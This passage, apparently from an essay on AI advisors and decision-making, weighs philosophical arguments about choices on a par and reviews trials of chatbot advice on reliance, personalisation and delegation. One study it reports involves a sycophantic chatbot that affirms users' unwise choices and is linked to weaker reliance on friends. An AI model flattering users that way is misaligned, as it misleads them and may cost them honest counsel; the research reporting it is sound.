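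The argument works only if some options are on a par. Villiger lists other explanations of why choices feel hard, including that we don't know enough. If the would-be musician is torn only because he has no idea how lonely he would be on tour, there is an answer, and a good advisor could help him find it. He can't tell from the feeling alone which kind of difficulty he faces. So it would be sensible for him to learn all he can first, and to treat the choice as his to make only if he is still torn afterwards.

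Even then, a happiness advisor can probably still recommend one life over the other. If music would bring him a happiness of 7.2 and accountancy 7.0, it will recommend music. Someone who believes in parity can accept both figures and reply that they don't settle which life to choose, because happiness is only one of the things that matter. A hedonist can't give that reply, and for her two lives could be on a par only if amounts of happiness were themselves too vague to rank.

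Advisors may also lack the data to produce such figures. Villiger notes that other people's ratings of a new experience are meaningless to you unless their scale matches yours in at least two places. Similarly, you can't interpret a reading of 40 on a stranger's thermometer until you know, for instance, what it shows when water freezes and when it boils. Nobody has found two such points for the value of becoming a parent.

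### Trials of AI advice

Millions of people now ask chatbots for personal advice, so researchers can study what they do with it. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had people talk to an AI for twenty minutes about topics such as health, careers and relationships. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) write in *Tailored to you* that participants reported following the AI's advice. In Anderson and colleagues' summary of the result, people readily take such advice but their well-being does not improve.

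Someone who follows advice hasn't necessarily handed over the decision, since she may have thought about it and agreed. The lack of improvement counts against the idea that today's chatbots already work like the earring, but an advisor that gave better advice might do better. A trial like this also can't show whether anyone lost autonomy without feeling it, because the questionnaires ask people how they feel.

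Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied flattering advice in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks, often about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as neglecting their sleep or ending a friendship.

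People generally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among participants who used the flattering chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with other people. How good participants felt in general did not differ between the three chatbots. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their preferred chatbot gave the most useful advice.

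The differences are small, and satisfaction with social life was one of the study's exploratory measures. The flattering chatbot is also nearly the opposite of the earring, because it leaves the decision with the user and approves of whatever she has decided. The trial therefore shows how people may come to rely on an advisor without giving up any decisions to it. They may stop hearing from friends whose disagreement would have helped them decide well. Kirk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about emotional conversations with AI, which they thought might keep people from something better rather than harm them directly.

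Akbulut and colleagues studied what happens when an advisor has more information about the person, as the earring does after a few years. For five days, 992 people talked about relationships with one of three chatbots. One had no information about them, one received summaries of their earlier conversations, and one had a profile from a long questionnaire. In the first session, people using either personalised version were less inclined to follow its advice than people using the ordinary one. Willingness to follow advice rose from day to day in all three groups, as did people's sense that the chatbot was competent and close to them.

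After the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or even an expert. Personalisation made no difference to their confidence in their own abilities. Every group used a chatbot and the topic changed each day, so the researchers can't be sure that repeated use caused the increase in comfort, or that habit leads people to hand over decisions whether or not an advisor knows them well. Five days is also too short to find out whether anyone's judgement declines from lack of use.

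The most direct evidence about handing decisions over comes from *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values and then considered eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors responded to each dilemma. One recommended the option that the person's values seemed to favour and appealed to those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option, for instance by telling someone devoted to her friends that staying at home would help her sustain the friendship without exhausting herself.

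When participants chose which advisor they would ask, they picked the one that matched only their values 40 percent of the time, the one that matched both their values and the option those values favoured 31 percent of the time, and the one that matched only the option 29 percent of the time. This fits the idea that advice should give a person a reason she can recognise, even when she doesn't like the conclusion. It isn't proof, because the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, and some participants may simply have wanted to stay at home.

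Participants then considered new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job applicants, and could refuse to use any of the advisors. They refused 12 percent of the time when the advisor would only be consulted, 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38 percent when it would act for them. The drafting tasks differed from the others, but consulting and acting involved the same six situations, so the rise from 12 to 38 percent is a fair measure of how much less willing people were to let an advisor act than to consult one. People with stronger values were also more likely to refuse advice and drafts.

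These choices were hypothetical, and participants may have worried about the advisor's mistakes as much as about losing control. To separate the two worries, researchers would have to offer people an advisor they knew to be reliable and see how many still refused. Participants were willing to let even an advisor they had just met act for them 62 percent of the time.
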